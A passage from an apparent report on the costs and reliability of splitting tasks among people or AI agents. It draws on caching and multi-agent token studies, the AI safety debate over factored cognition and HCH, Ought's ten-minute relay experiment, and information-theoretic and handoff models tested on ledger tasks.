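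Measurements show that caching changes the comparison. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching lowered the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) compared an agent that kept its full record with one that used a regularly updated selection of it. On the 60-link tasks without caching, the full record cost $2.03 and the selection cost $0.74. With caching, the full record was cheaper, at $0.37 against $0.66, because each update to the selection changed the text and forced the provider to store it again. The agent with the full record was still less reliable.

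### What separation costs in practice

Even at cached prices, rereading is the largest expense in long sessions. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that it made up as much as 73% of total cost. A simple text search late in a session can be expensive even if it adds almost nothing to the record, because the model has to reread everything before it.

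Much of a session's history is irrelevant to the current step. To estimate how much, researchers had a model mark which earlier steps each step depended on, then recalculated the cost as if each subtask had carried only the history it needed. In sessions with less than 25,000 tokens of context, this cut input tokens by 8% and cost by 2%. In sessions with more than 100,000, it cut input tokens by 33% and cost by 30%. Longer sessions gained more because they contained more independent lines of work.

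These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the marking relied on hindsight and no agent had to work with the reduced record or write a brief. Park and colleagues also built a working version, which replaces most of a finished subtask's history with a short summary. On coding tasks with a small model, it reduced cached reading by 25%. But new input rose by 24%, partly because the provider had to store the rewritten record and partly because the agent went back for information the summary had left out. The average cost per task fell only from $0.0202 to $0.0190, or about 6%.

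Systems with many agents often repeat far more than they need to. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes pipelines in which every call in a group repeats the instructions, the task's context and the earlier agents' results in full. Ray's system gives each agent only the results it depends on, and asks for shorter answers where it can. On a 14-agent pipeline for researching business competitors, it used 51% fewer input tokens than a version built by hand with a common toolkit, and its quality score was slightly higher. So about half of the hand-built version's input was avoidable, which premise 2 would not lead one to expect. However, the pipeline's designer had to do the extra work of declaring in advance which agents depended on which.

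The most widely quoted figures come from Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends subagents to search for information. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the company's 2025 account, in which agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The nearly fourfold difference between the two doesn't isolate the effect of splitting a task, because people give these systems different tasks and probably give the multi-agent ones bigger questions. The extra tokens also brought better results. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* repeats the company's claim that the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal tests.

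Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Coleman's *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (2026). Anthropic attributed the increase to copying context between agents, sending messages to coordinate them, and summarising results to hand over.

The rereading formula predicts the opposite, so real subagents must be doing much more than an equal part of the original steps. In the example with 100 steps and a 2,000-token brief, five subagents would read three times as much as the single agent only if each took about 73 steps instead of 20. Some of this extra work may be useful, such as following more leads or checking a result twice, but a large overlap share would look the same in the published totals. In October 2026 Anthropic was advising developers that using fewer subagents,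 and giving the main agent information as it needs it, can improve quality as well as reduce cost and delay.

### Whose time is scarce

When a person writes the briefs and machines read them, adding up everyone's hours no longer makes sense. Suppose the pharmacist writes five briefs of 16,000 tokens each. At 240 words a minute, five people would each need 50 minutes to read one, or more than four hours combined. With caching, five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 could reread their briefs at each of 20 steps for a total of about 70 cents. If the pharmacist's time costs $60 an hour, 12 minutes on a single brief costs $12.

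In this arrangement, the budget depends heavily on writing time and hardly at all on the overlap share. The pharmacist would waste time if she spent half an hour condensing a long document just to shorten the model's input. She could attach the whole document instead, although a longer brief may include material that biases the answer or distracts from the question.

When a person delegates to machines, the formula counts only the person's hours, U + nw + c. The easy problem then takes four hours of the person's time instead of 12. The hard one still takes 12, even if the subanswerers are free and instant, because the person must understand the problem before splitting it, and the machines take over only two hours of work.

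The number of briefs can also limit how much work a person can delegate. Slides from a course at UT Austin describe an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in two weeks, using about 2,000 sessions. The total cost was less than $20,000, or under $10 per session. If a person had written a 12-minute brief for each session, the writing would have taken 400 hours, five times what one person works in two weeks. At $60 an hour, each brief would have cost $12, more than the session it started.

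A project of that size is therefore practical only if the agents write most of the briefs themselves or one set of instructions serves many sessions. Then nw in the formula is machine time, which is cheap, and the person explains the purpose only once, to the top-level agent.

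## The view that enough context is most of the problem

The calculations so far assumed an overlap share of 10% or 100%. Premise 2 is that the share is close to 100%, because a subanswerer who knows enough to answer well has already had to understand most of the problem. People who find this convincing argue mostly from their experience of working in teams. There is also one experiment, in which programmers tried to solve problems ten minutes at a time.

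### Explaining something to a copy of yourself

Ought planned to pass each problem in that experiment from one programmer to the next. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a problem about cubes might take one person around five hours. Before anyone had taken part, he predicted that it would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns. That is over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns.

His reason was that explaining is hard even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer, and much harder between different people. The copies share vocabulary, background knowledge and habits of thought, so explaining should be about as easy for them as it ever gets. If it is still slow, the likely cause is how much there is to explain.

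The forecast also depends heavily on the length of a turn. Suppose each turn lasts t minutes and each person needs r of them to catch up. Only t − r minutes go to new work, so the relay takes t/(t − r) times as long as one person working without interruption. If ten-minute turns slow the work by a factor of 50, each person spends 9 minutes and 48 seconds catching up and 12 seconds on new work. With the same catch-up time, 15-minute turns would slow the work by a factor of 2.9, and 30-minute turns by only 1.5. Shah later said he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

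He was also more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, because someone could probably explain how to solve one in under ten. Even then, he thought the fifth person might well ignore everyone's notes and work out the answer from the problem statement.

### When abstractions leak

An abstraction is a simplified description that lets someone use a thing without knowing how it works. A driver needs to know the pedals and the steering wheel, not the engine. Programmers say an abstraction leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter, as when a driver's brakes overheat on a long descent. Splitting a question depends on abstractions, because each answer has to stand in for all the work that produced it.

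Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in engineering, thinks all abstractions leak. In his experience, ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but they have to constantly explain things to each other and end up with "heavily-overlapping understandings" of the task. He expects replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

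At his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the data sheets for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He was not the best person for any of these tasks. But the best way to solve a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away when someone noticed that the users wanted something slightly different, and only a person who knew about both areas could see these solutions.

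The clinic could easily run into this. Suppose the person with the dizziness question finds that B makes people dizzy for about three hours after each dose. She might report that the dizziness is manageable because patients can take B at bedtime. But many frail patients get up in the night to use the bathroom, so bedtime could be the worst time for them. Whether the dizziness is manageable depends on how the patients live, which nobody had thought of as part of a question about side effects.

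A manager can try to prevent this by keeping the teams' work separate. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online debate, includes a warning that relying on a presumed separation will often do more harm than good, though it also notes that many fields have standard divisions of work that function well. The danger is greatest when the division is new and nobody has yet found where the separation fails.

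Byrnes's experience is good evidence that the overlap share can be high, but it isn't evidence that splitting saves nothing. His ten engineers understood much of the same material and still did better than one, which the labour formula allows when there is enough other work to divide. His 100 people would fail because each would spend most of a short stay catching up.

### Facts that nobody thought to mention

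Byrnes also argues that a delegator could not have known to include some relevant facts. He imagines someone who sits quietly in a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea, then immediately says that he tried it last week and it didn't work. Nobody could have asked him about it beforehand, because nobody knew the idea would come up, and until then he had no reason to mention it.

Byrnes thinks a single mind works in much the same way. A programmer can get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because she will remember the exceptions when she sees a file path or a call to a system library. He compares factored cognition to presenting a report at the meeting and then leaving the room, so that anything the person would have remembered later is lost.

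The clinic's water tablets are an example of this. The pharmacist knows that most of her patients take them, and the person with the dizziness question knows that the study excluded people who do. Neither fact is remarkable on its own, and each person knows hundreds like it. Only someone who knows both facts can see the mistake. If the pharmacist can't tell which of her facts will matter, she can be sure of preventing such mistakes only by including all of them in the brief. This is the best support for premise 2, because the brief has to be long even if very few of the facts turn out to be relevant.

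But the argument assumes that the pharmacist and the subanswerer can't talk again. Suppose the pharmacist knows 1,000 facts about her patients, and the study had ten rules for excluding people. The subanswerer can send back the ten rules, and the pharmacist will see within a minute that one of them describes most of her patients. Sending the subanswerer her 1,000 facts would also have exposed the mistake, but that list is a hundred times longer. Some versions of HCH allow this by letting a person consult the same subanswerer repeatedly.

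It works here because anyone who reads medical studies knows that the exclusions matter. The man in the meeting had no such list to send and would have had to write down everything he had ever tried, so a second exchange reduces the problem without removing it. Byrnes says only that he is "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition, and agrees that it may be worth trying.

### The lawyer and the business owner

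John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, wrote a well-known attack on this whole approach in 2022. He presented it as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, not his considered opinion. He argued that we don't need to wait for experiments to learn whether people can split up intellectual work, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows that people do it badly.

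One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to draw up a contract. She has a rough idea of what she wants but knows little about contracts, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He says the same of a product designer who can't write code and the engineer who works for her, and of a customer who relies on an honest mortgage salesman. These problems are old, and people have had strong financial reasons to solve them, yet Wentworth knows of no good general solution.

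He had seen the designer and mortgage cases himself, but he gives no measurements for any of the three. Even if he is right about all of them, they show a loss of quality rather than a loss of the savings. The lawyer's brief doesn't give him sufficient context, since he would do better if he knew everything the owner knows. But without him, the owner would have to spend years studying law. An hour of imperfect explanation saves her nearly all of that time, and she would happily accept the result for most contracts.

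The examples matter more for overseeing AI, the use Wentworth had in mind, because a small loss of quality at each step could add up. He accepts that some problems can be split, citing assembly lines. But he objects that making AI safe involves a great many subproblems, and that a single one that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the result. If each of 100 subproblems independently had a 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them did would be 37%. A delegator who could recognise the difficult ones might keep them whole, unless they were too big for anyone to handle alone.

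### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers in Ought's relay experiment worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple example is to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found an answer that the website accepted. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, wrote up the results with Owain Evans.

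The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 12 hours per solved problem, while one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each. This comparison makes the relay look worse than it was, because the 12 hours include work on problems the players left unfinished. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five or fewer players, so they ended within 50 minutes. The average problem received 72 minutes of work, and a single person who stopped after that long would also have left some unsolved.

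The problems described in most detail went very differently from each other:

| Problem | Turns | Approximate time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with an error in one line of code |

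The times assume that everyone used the full ten minutes. On Prize Strings, the players quickly built on each other's work and took no longer than one person might have. On Pandigital Step Numbers, they took more than four times the longest estimate for a person working alone and still didn't solve the problem.

That problem asks for numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and all ten digits appear, such as 9876543210. The players' program kept a row of marks to record which digits a number had used so far. One line of code wrongly left the first digit unmarked, so the program would have treated 9876543210 as having no 9. The error was still there when the 41st player finished, and Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure.

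With a two-sentence explanation of what that line was for, a competent programmer could probably have seen that it was wrong. But nobody knew which line to explain. The program was too large and complicated for anyone to search in ten minutes, and a player who hadn't understood it couldn't tell which parts were suspicious. If someone had divided the program into short stretches, written down what each was supposed to do, and given each player one to check, the players might have found the error. But whoever wrote those descriptions would have had to understand the whole program first.

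One player described a much easier case. According to the notes on a problem about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write this in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems, the same player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times needed the whole turn to read the problem and what others had tried.

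Some players also reduced the catching up by labelling their notes or crossing out dead ends, so that the next person could see what to read and what to skip. On Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, players used several turns to tidy the notes and write clear next steps. In at least one document, players proposed having some people do nothing but organise what was already there. The amount of catching up therefore depended on how people kept their notes as well as on the problem.

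Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone on Project Euler problems. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and thought that players might improve with practice. When someone later asked Goldhaber what he had learned about the larger question, he said the experiment hadn't been particularly informative. He couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

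The relay is also a limited test of premise 2, because it had no delegator to divide the problem and write a brief, and every player could see the whole problem statement and all the notes. It shows what happens when people have to catch up on everything. Premise 2 is about how much of that catching up a subanswerer could skip with a well-written brief, and the relay tested this only when a previous player happened to leave a clear next step. In 2019 Ought also ran experiments with software called Mosaic, in which people worked on a tree of questions and each saw only their own piece. Goldhaber and Evans say the relay matters less if this kind of splitting turns out to be the important one.

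Wentworth's account of the relay is much more negative. He had heard from a participant that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought a turn lasted about five minutes, but said he wasn't sure. He also recalls hearing in summer 2019, months after the relay had ended, that the experiment was still to come, so he may have confused it with Ought's later work.

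He says his version basically matches the write-up, and it does match on the low success rate and on some players spending their turns catching up. But the write-up also describes Prize Strings, where the players built on earlier work, and most of the 40 problems went unsolved with or without the notes. If one person solved some problems in a single turn, those problems were too small for splitting them to have saved any work, however much explaining they took.

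### Whether identical copies would do better

Several people replied that Wentworth had relied too much on human organisations. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, pointed out that people in a company have different interests, even if most of them are trying to help, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person. Employees are also expensive, so a company can't keep adding coordinators, while HCH has unlimited free labour. Dai noted that economic theories of why firms exist attribute nearly all of firms' inefficiencies to differing interests, which implies that most of those inefficiencies should disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

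Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty would remain, because people also need information from each other. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of someone who wanted to know how quickly fatty deposits in arteries come and go. Thousands of people could probably have answered easily and would have been happy to, but a clear answer was still hard to find.

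Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then replaced the rules with a price. Each person could do as they liked, as long as they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, so the difficulty of negotiating had not come from selfishness, which supports Wentworth. But the example also counts against premise 2, because a single number replaced hours of explaining what each activity was worth to one person and how much it endangered the others.

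Dai said that explanations that take a lot of labour need not be a serious problem for HCH, since labour there is free. This is a good answer to premise 3, but it doesn't help with premise 2, because free labour doesn't give any one person more time to understand a long brief.

Shah's reply dealt more directly with how long an explanation takes. He pointed out that an organisation built from one AI model can work out a detailed way of cooperating once and every copy can use it, whereas each person in a human organisation has to learn it separately. He thought, without great confidence, that even the relay players could have done much better if they had agreed on a method beforehand. He also expected a group of copies of himself to do far better than he could alone, if they had time to get used to their method.

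Wentworth accepted the point about shared methods, but said that if proposals like HCH depend on them, they should be central to those proposals and people should already be testing them on humans. He was less impressed by Shah's other suggestion, that a very large tree might work in ways that no human organisation can. He said that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. He thought a group of copies of himself would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies, and he expected a small team of them to do much better than he does alone.

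A shared method shortens only part of a brief. If the copies already know how to lay out notes, how to mark a dead end and what a finished answer looks like, they only have to explain what is particular to the problem, such as how the clinic's patients live. The players' labels and crossings-out suggest that explaining the method can take up a lot of the brief when nobody has agreed on anything in advance. The length of the explanation of the problem itself varies from problem to problem, and neither Shah nor Wentworth estimated it.

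### Problems whose parts depend on each other

Premise 2 is most plausible when a problem takes a long time to understand and what one person learns about their part often changes what the others should be doing. With Byrnes's device, for example, a fault in the laser could be a reason to change the algorithm. The premise is also plausible when the task is to find a mistake that could be anywhere, as in the program that 41 people worked on. In these cases the delegator can't say in advance what a subanswerer will need to know, so a brief that is sure to be good enough will contain most of the problem. People with short turns will spend nearly all of each turn reading it.

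The evidence doesn't show that most problems are like this. Companies are a poor guide, because they choose what to work on. One of Wentworth's critics pointed out that nearly all the start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees, which suggests that splitting work helps. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The critic then wondered whether big companies are by definition working on problems that can be split, since they would otherwise have no reason to hire more people. If so, we can learn little about other problems from their success. We can also learn little from their employees' frustrations unless we know how often the work would have gone better undivided.

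Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would then use ten times as much labour as one person but finish the same project ten times as fast. Premise 2 is supposed to rule out such a large saving in time.

A problem can also be hard to understand as a whole and still contain parts that are easy to delegate. Someone first had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the fast primality test, but the person who wrote the test didn't have to repeat that work.

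## What a summary loses, and when the loss is worth accepting

So far this report has counted only the work of writing and reading a brief. A brief that is shorter than the whole problem can also make the answer less accurate, because the subanswerer can't use what the delegator left out. A general result in information theory supports keeping the problem whole for a reader who makes perfect use of everything in front of her, but neither people nor AI models do that.

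### Why an ideal reader never gains from a summary

Suppose the clinic's pharmacist wants to know whether changing drugs would lead to more falls. The correct answer is Y, and everything in her records is C. She writes a colleague a summary of C, called M. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses these symbols to compare one AI agent that has the full context with several agents that pass each other messages made from it.

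The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount by which reading C reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The pharmacist wrote M from C alone, so M can be informative about Y only through what it preserves of C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives:

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The same holds for error rates. A colleague who had all of C could write the summary M herself, ignore everything else, and answer just as a reader of M would, with the same error rate. Since she could also use other methods, her lowest possible error rate can't be higher than that of someone who has only M.

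For example, suppose that yes and no are equally likely at first, and that the full records would make an ideal reader 90% sure of one or the other. She starts with one bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the records gave her 0.53 bits of information. If the summary reverses the records' verdict one time in four, its reader can be only 70% sure, and she still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Better reasoning can't recover the lost 0.41 bits without new evidence.

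Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts to answer. They gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the five systems, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Subtasks in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate on the whole question |
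|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. At every cap from 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though many of the individual differences were too small to show which system was better. At 10,000 tokens, the two systems that split the question into subtasks scored about three and four points below the single agent, while the three that gave every agent the whole question scored less than one point below it. This pattern would be expected if the loss came from splitting the question rather than from the number of agents. The single agent also used far less of its token allowance than the others.

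When the single agent and the sequential system disagreed, the sequential system had often strayed from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions and the sequential system alone on 72. In 23 of those 124 cases, the sequential system wrote down the right answer while reasoning but then returned a different one. Tran and Kiela concluded that the single agent did better in these cases because it kept closer to the question's conditions.

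### Measuring the loss

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, give a formula for the size of the loss. They write H for everything the sender knows, which is what C stood for above. The reader states a probability for each possible answer, and her penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the right one. With this way of scoring, an ideal reader who has M instead of H does worse on average by:

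I(Y;H|M)

The loss is the information about Y that H would still provide to someone who has read M. In the falls example, it is 0.88 minus 0.47, or 0.41 bits.

The loss is zero if and only if an ideal reader would assign every possible answer the same probability given M as given H. This is the formal definition of sufficiency, and it matches the earlier description of sufficient context.

The formula takes Y as given, but for a brief, choosing Y is part of the problem, and the choice depends on the purpose. If Y is the share of people in the main trial who reported dizziness, the six-word brief was sufficient and "6%" was the right answer, but the same brief was badly insufficient if Y is the figure the clinic needs to predict falls. We have to choose Y before we can ask how much information about it a message preserves.

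Ao and colleagues also prove that no network of agents can beat an ideal decision maker who has all the same evidence, including anything the agents look up along the way. For the clinic, that decision maker would be one person who knows the patients and has read every study of B. The proof puts no limit on how much that person can take in.

In a chain of handoffs, each summary of a summary can lose more information but cannot recover any that was already lost. Ao and colleagues tested chains of agents on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first agent had to describe what each question was about without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question or its four options. Chains of two, three and five agents got 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5% right, compared with 90.7% for GPT-4.1 mini alone. The five-agent score is below the 25% expected from guessing. Because the first agent was restricted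 in this way, the results are weak evidence about well-written briefs, but they show how badly a description of a question can work as a substitute for the question.

Ao and colleagues compared two kinds of message in three-agent chains on 50 of the questions. Accuracy was 58.1% with prose and 75.2% when the first agent instead passed on its probability for each of the four options. The probabilities were much shorter than the prose, but they also amounted to an answer, which the agents writing prose were told to leave out.

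Sometimes the underlying facts are a better message than a probability. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order is right, whatever it has seen. Combining these reports doesn't help determine whether the order is right, but comparing the names of the two connectors would. In this case I(Y;H|M) is one bit. On a similar but more complicated task, combining such probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60.

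An answerer who told the clinic only that the dizziness was "manageable" would cause the same kind of loss, even if she had judged her evidence perfectly.

Chu and Shen checked the formula in nine more settings where the predicted loss varied. For the larger of their two main models, the observed penalty was always within 0.03 bits of the prediction. So the formula can describe real systems well when the tasks are artificial and someone can calculate the right probabilities, which nobody can do for the clinic's records.

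In terms of the formula, premise 2 claims that, for most problems, any message with a loss near zero is almost as large as H. Another of Chu and Shen's tasks shows how much the size of the message can depend on who speaks first. One agent holds a manual of yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry matters. If the manual has 1,024 entries and the first agent doesn't know which one the second needs, it has to send roughly the whole manual. If the second agent can name the entry first, that takes 10 bits, and the reply takes one. The pharmacist's thousand facts about her patients and the study's ten rules for excluding people have the same structure.

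In the experiment, the manuals had 16 or 64 entries, and the agents could send each other 64 tokens. When the agent with the query spoke first, two Qwen models were right in all 100 cases. When the agent with the manual instead sent as many entries as would fit, they were right in 74. A compact code that fitted the entire manual into the message removed the difference. Asking first also depends on the agent stating its query, and a third model, Gemma, left the query out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

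### Readers who can't use everything they have

All of these results are limited by their assumption of an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela explicitly assume "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent uses all the information in a long text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that standard information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power.

A real reader can learn from a message that contains nothing new. The clinic's prescription records determine how many patients take water tablets, so a note saying "412 of 500" adds nothing for an ideal reader who has the records. Someone with 15 minutes and 500 paper files will learn a lot from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for such limits. By this measure, processing a text can increase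 the information it gives a particular reader, which the data processing inequality rules out for an ideal reader.

Tran and Kiela's reasoning allows for this. If the single agent effectively works from a damaged version of C, while the summary came from C itself, the inequality no longer determines whether that version or the summary is more informative. They tested this by damaging the text that a single agent and a sequential system received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential system was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect, but when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Random tokens are an odd substitute for a long working session, so these tests show that the order can reverse, but not when it would in ordinary use.

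Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, found a much larger effect with undamaged text. A small model had to choose the next step in a task, with help from a larger model that had seen more of the context. On the ContextBench benchmark, the small model chose correctly 63.3% of the time with no help and 77.5% with a short message from the larger model, but only 29.4% with the full context, which could not have hurt an ideal reader.

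A short message provably beats the full context when the burden it removes is greater than the combined harm from the information it leaves out and any extra difficulty the reader has with its form. That difficulty can make even a sufficient message fail. Chu and Shen saw a mild case of this when they packed a manual of 1,024 entries into a code short enough to send whole. The reader had all the information but was right in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it was right in all 25.

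The same message can also hurt a reader who didn't need it. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark, the small model was right 88.9% of the time without help and 90.3% with the full context, but only 65.3% with the larger model's messages. Messages from a copy of the small model raised its score on ToolSandbox to 91.7% but lowered its score on ContextBench to 56.5%. Xie and colleagues therefore expect a stronger message writer to help only when enough is missing from the reader's own view. A pharmacist who writes one standard brief for her eight subanswerers may be helping some and confusing others.

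### How many steps before a fresh start pays

The length of a full record makes an agent perform worse, but an agent that starts from a summary lacks whatever the summary left out. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) work out when the length does more harm than the missing information.

They consider a task of L steps that succeeds only if every step does, and assume that steps fail independently. The chance that a step fails, ε, rises with the context load c, the amount of text in view. Instead of ε itself they use g = −log(1 − ε), because chances of success multiply from step to step while these logarithms add. For small chances the two are almost equal, so a 5% chance of failure gives a g of 0.051. In the simplest case g rises in a straight line:

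g = g₀ + λc

Here λ is the added risk per token in view. The task statement has c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so an agent working alone has c₀ + kt tokens in view at step t. Now suppose a new agent takes over at every step, starting from a summary of s tokens. It has only c₀ + s + k tokens in view. The extra risk for the agent working alone at step t is therefore:

λ(k(t − 1) − s)

Each handoff also has a handoff loss h, the drop in reliability from working from a summary instead of the full record, excluding the effect of the lighter load. Anchan and Sen call this the "handoff tax". It is similar to I(Y;H|M), but it describes the agents doing the work rather than an ideal reader, and the two numbers need not agree.

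There are L − 1 handoffs. Adding up the extra risk from step 2 to step L gives (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs), and the handoffs cost (L − 1)h. Splitting is more reliable when the first total is larger, which means when:

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In their worked example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, h is 0.02, and λ is 0.000005, so every extra 1,000 tokens in view adds about half a percentage point to the chance of failure. They chose plausible values rather than measuring them. The formula gives 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so handing off after every transaction becomes more reliable at 22 transactions.

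Handing off that often is wasteful, however. If each agent takes m steps, its own growing record adds about λkm/2 to the risk of each step, and its share of the handoff adds h/m. The first grows with m and the second shrinks. For a long task, their sum is smallest at:

m = √(2h/(λk))

In the example this is 4.47, so each agent should take four or five transactions. With a task statement of 1,000 tokens and a g₀ of 0.002, a single agent would complete a 100-transaction ledger without error about twice in 100,000 attempts. Using a new agent for every transaction would raise the success rate to 5%, and using one for every five would raise it to 16%. Splitting also starts to help earlier when each agent takes several transactions, from the eighth transaction instead of the 22nd.

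If λ is zero, so that a longer record does no harm, splitting doesn't improve reliability at any length. This agrees with Tran and Kiela's result for a perfect reader. Premise 2 concerns the brief's length, s. If the brief must contain nearly everything so far, s is close to k(t − 1), and the saving at each step disappears. Splitting then can't improve reliability, however large λ is. In the example, it is worthwhile because 300 tokens can stand in for a record that grows to 40,000.

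### How long the summary should be

A longer summary leaves out less, but it also adds to the load of the agent that reads it. Anchan and Sen's rule for the best length is:

−h′(s) = λ

A summary is worth lengthening until the reduction in handoff loss from one more token equals the risk that the token adds. This rule assumes that each agent takes one step. An agent that takes five steps has the summary in view for all of them, so each token has to reduce the handoff loss five times as much to be worth adding.

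With the example's values, a 100-token paragraph adds 0.0025 to the risk over five steps. It is worth including if it prevents more than one failure in every 400 handoffs. By that standard, the pharmacist should mention the water tablets even if she thinks they probably won't matter.

The rule also works only if the benefit of extra length shrinks smoothly, and it may not. A summary of the clinic's patients could be nearly useless until it is long enough to include one particular fact. A writer who tests slightly longer and slightly shorter versions might then settle on a length far from the best.

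### A test on ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested their predictions on ledgers like the one in the example, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from three to twelve steps earlier, and identified it only by a reference number. To process these, an agent needed either the earlier record or a note containing the amount.

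One system was a single agent with one growing conversation. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens for the next agent. The agents were instructed to include the balance, every open hold, and the last twelve transactions in the note.

Before making a prediction, they needed the two quantities in the formula. The single agent's failure rate rose from 2.7% per step with less than 2,000 tokens in view to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they ran twelve transactions on each of 100 separate ledgers. They then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Agents that continued with the full record failed on 5.2% of steps, while agents that started from a note did better at all three lengths:

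| Average length of note | Steps that failed | Handoff loss |
|---|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 |
| 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 |
| 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 |

Agents using the notes failed less often, but they also had only about 1,600 tokens in view instead of 6,200. Judging by the single agent's results, the shorter context should have reduced failures even more than it did. That shortfall is the handoff loss from using notes. At the middle length, the loss is 0.036, which lowers the chance of getting through the next five transactions by about 3.5%.

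These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the middle length runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the notes may have lost nothing. We also cannot be confident that longer notes lose less, although the three figures fall in that order.

Anchan and Sen used these measurements to predict how often each system would get every transaction right. They left out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. They compared the predictions with the systems' results on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

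| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Several agents: predicted | Several agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

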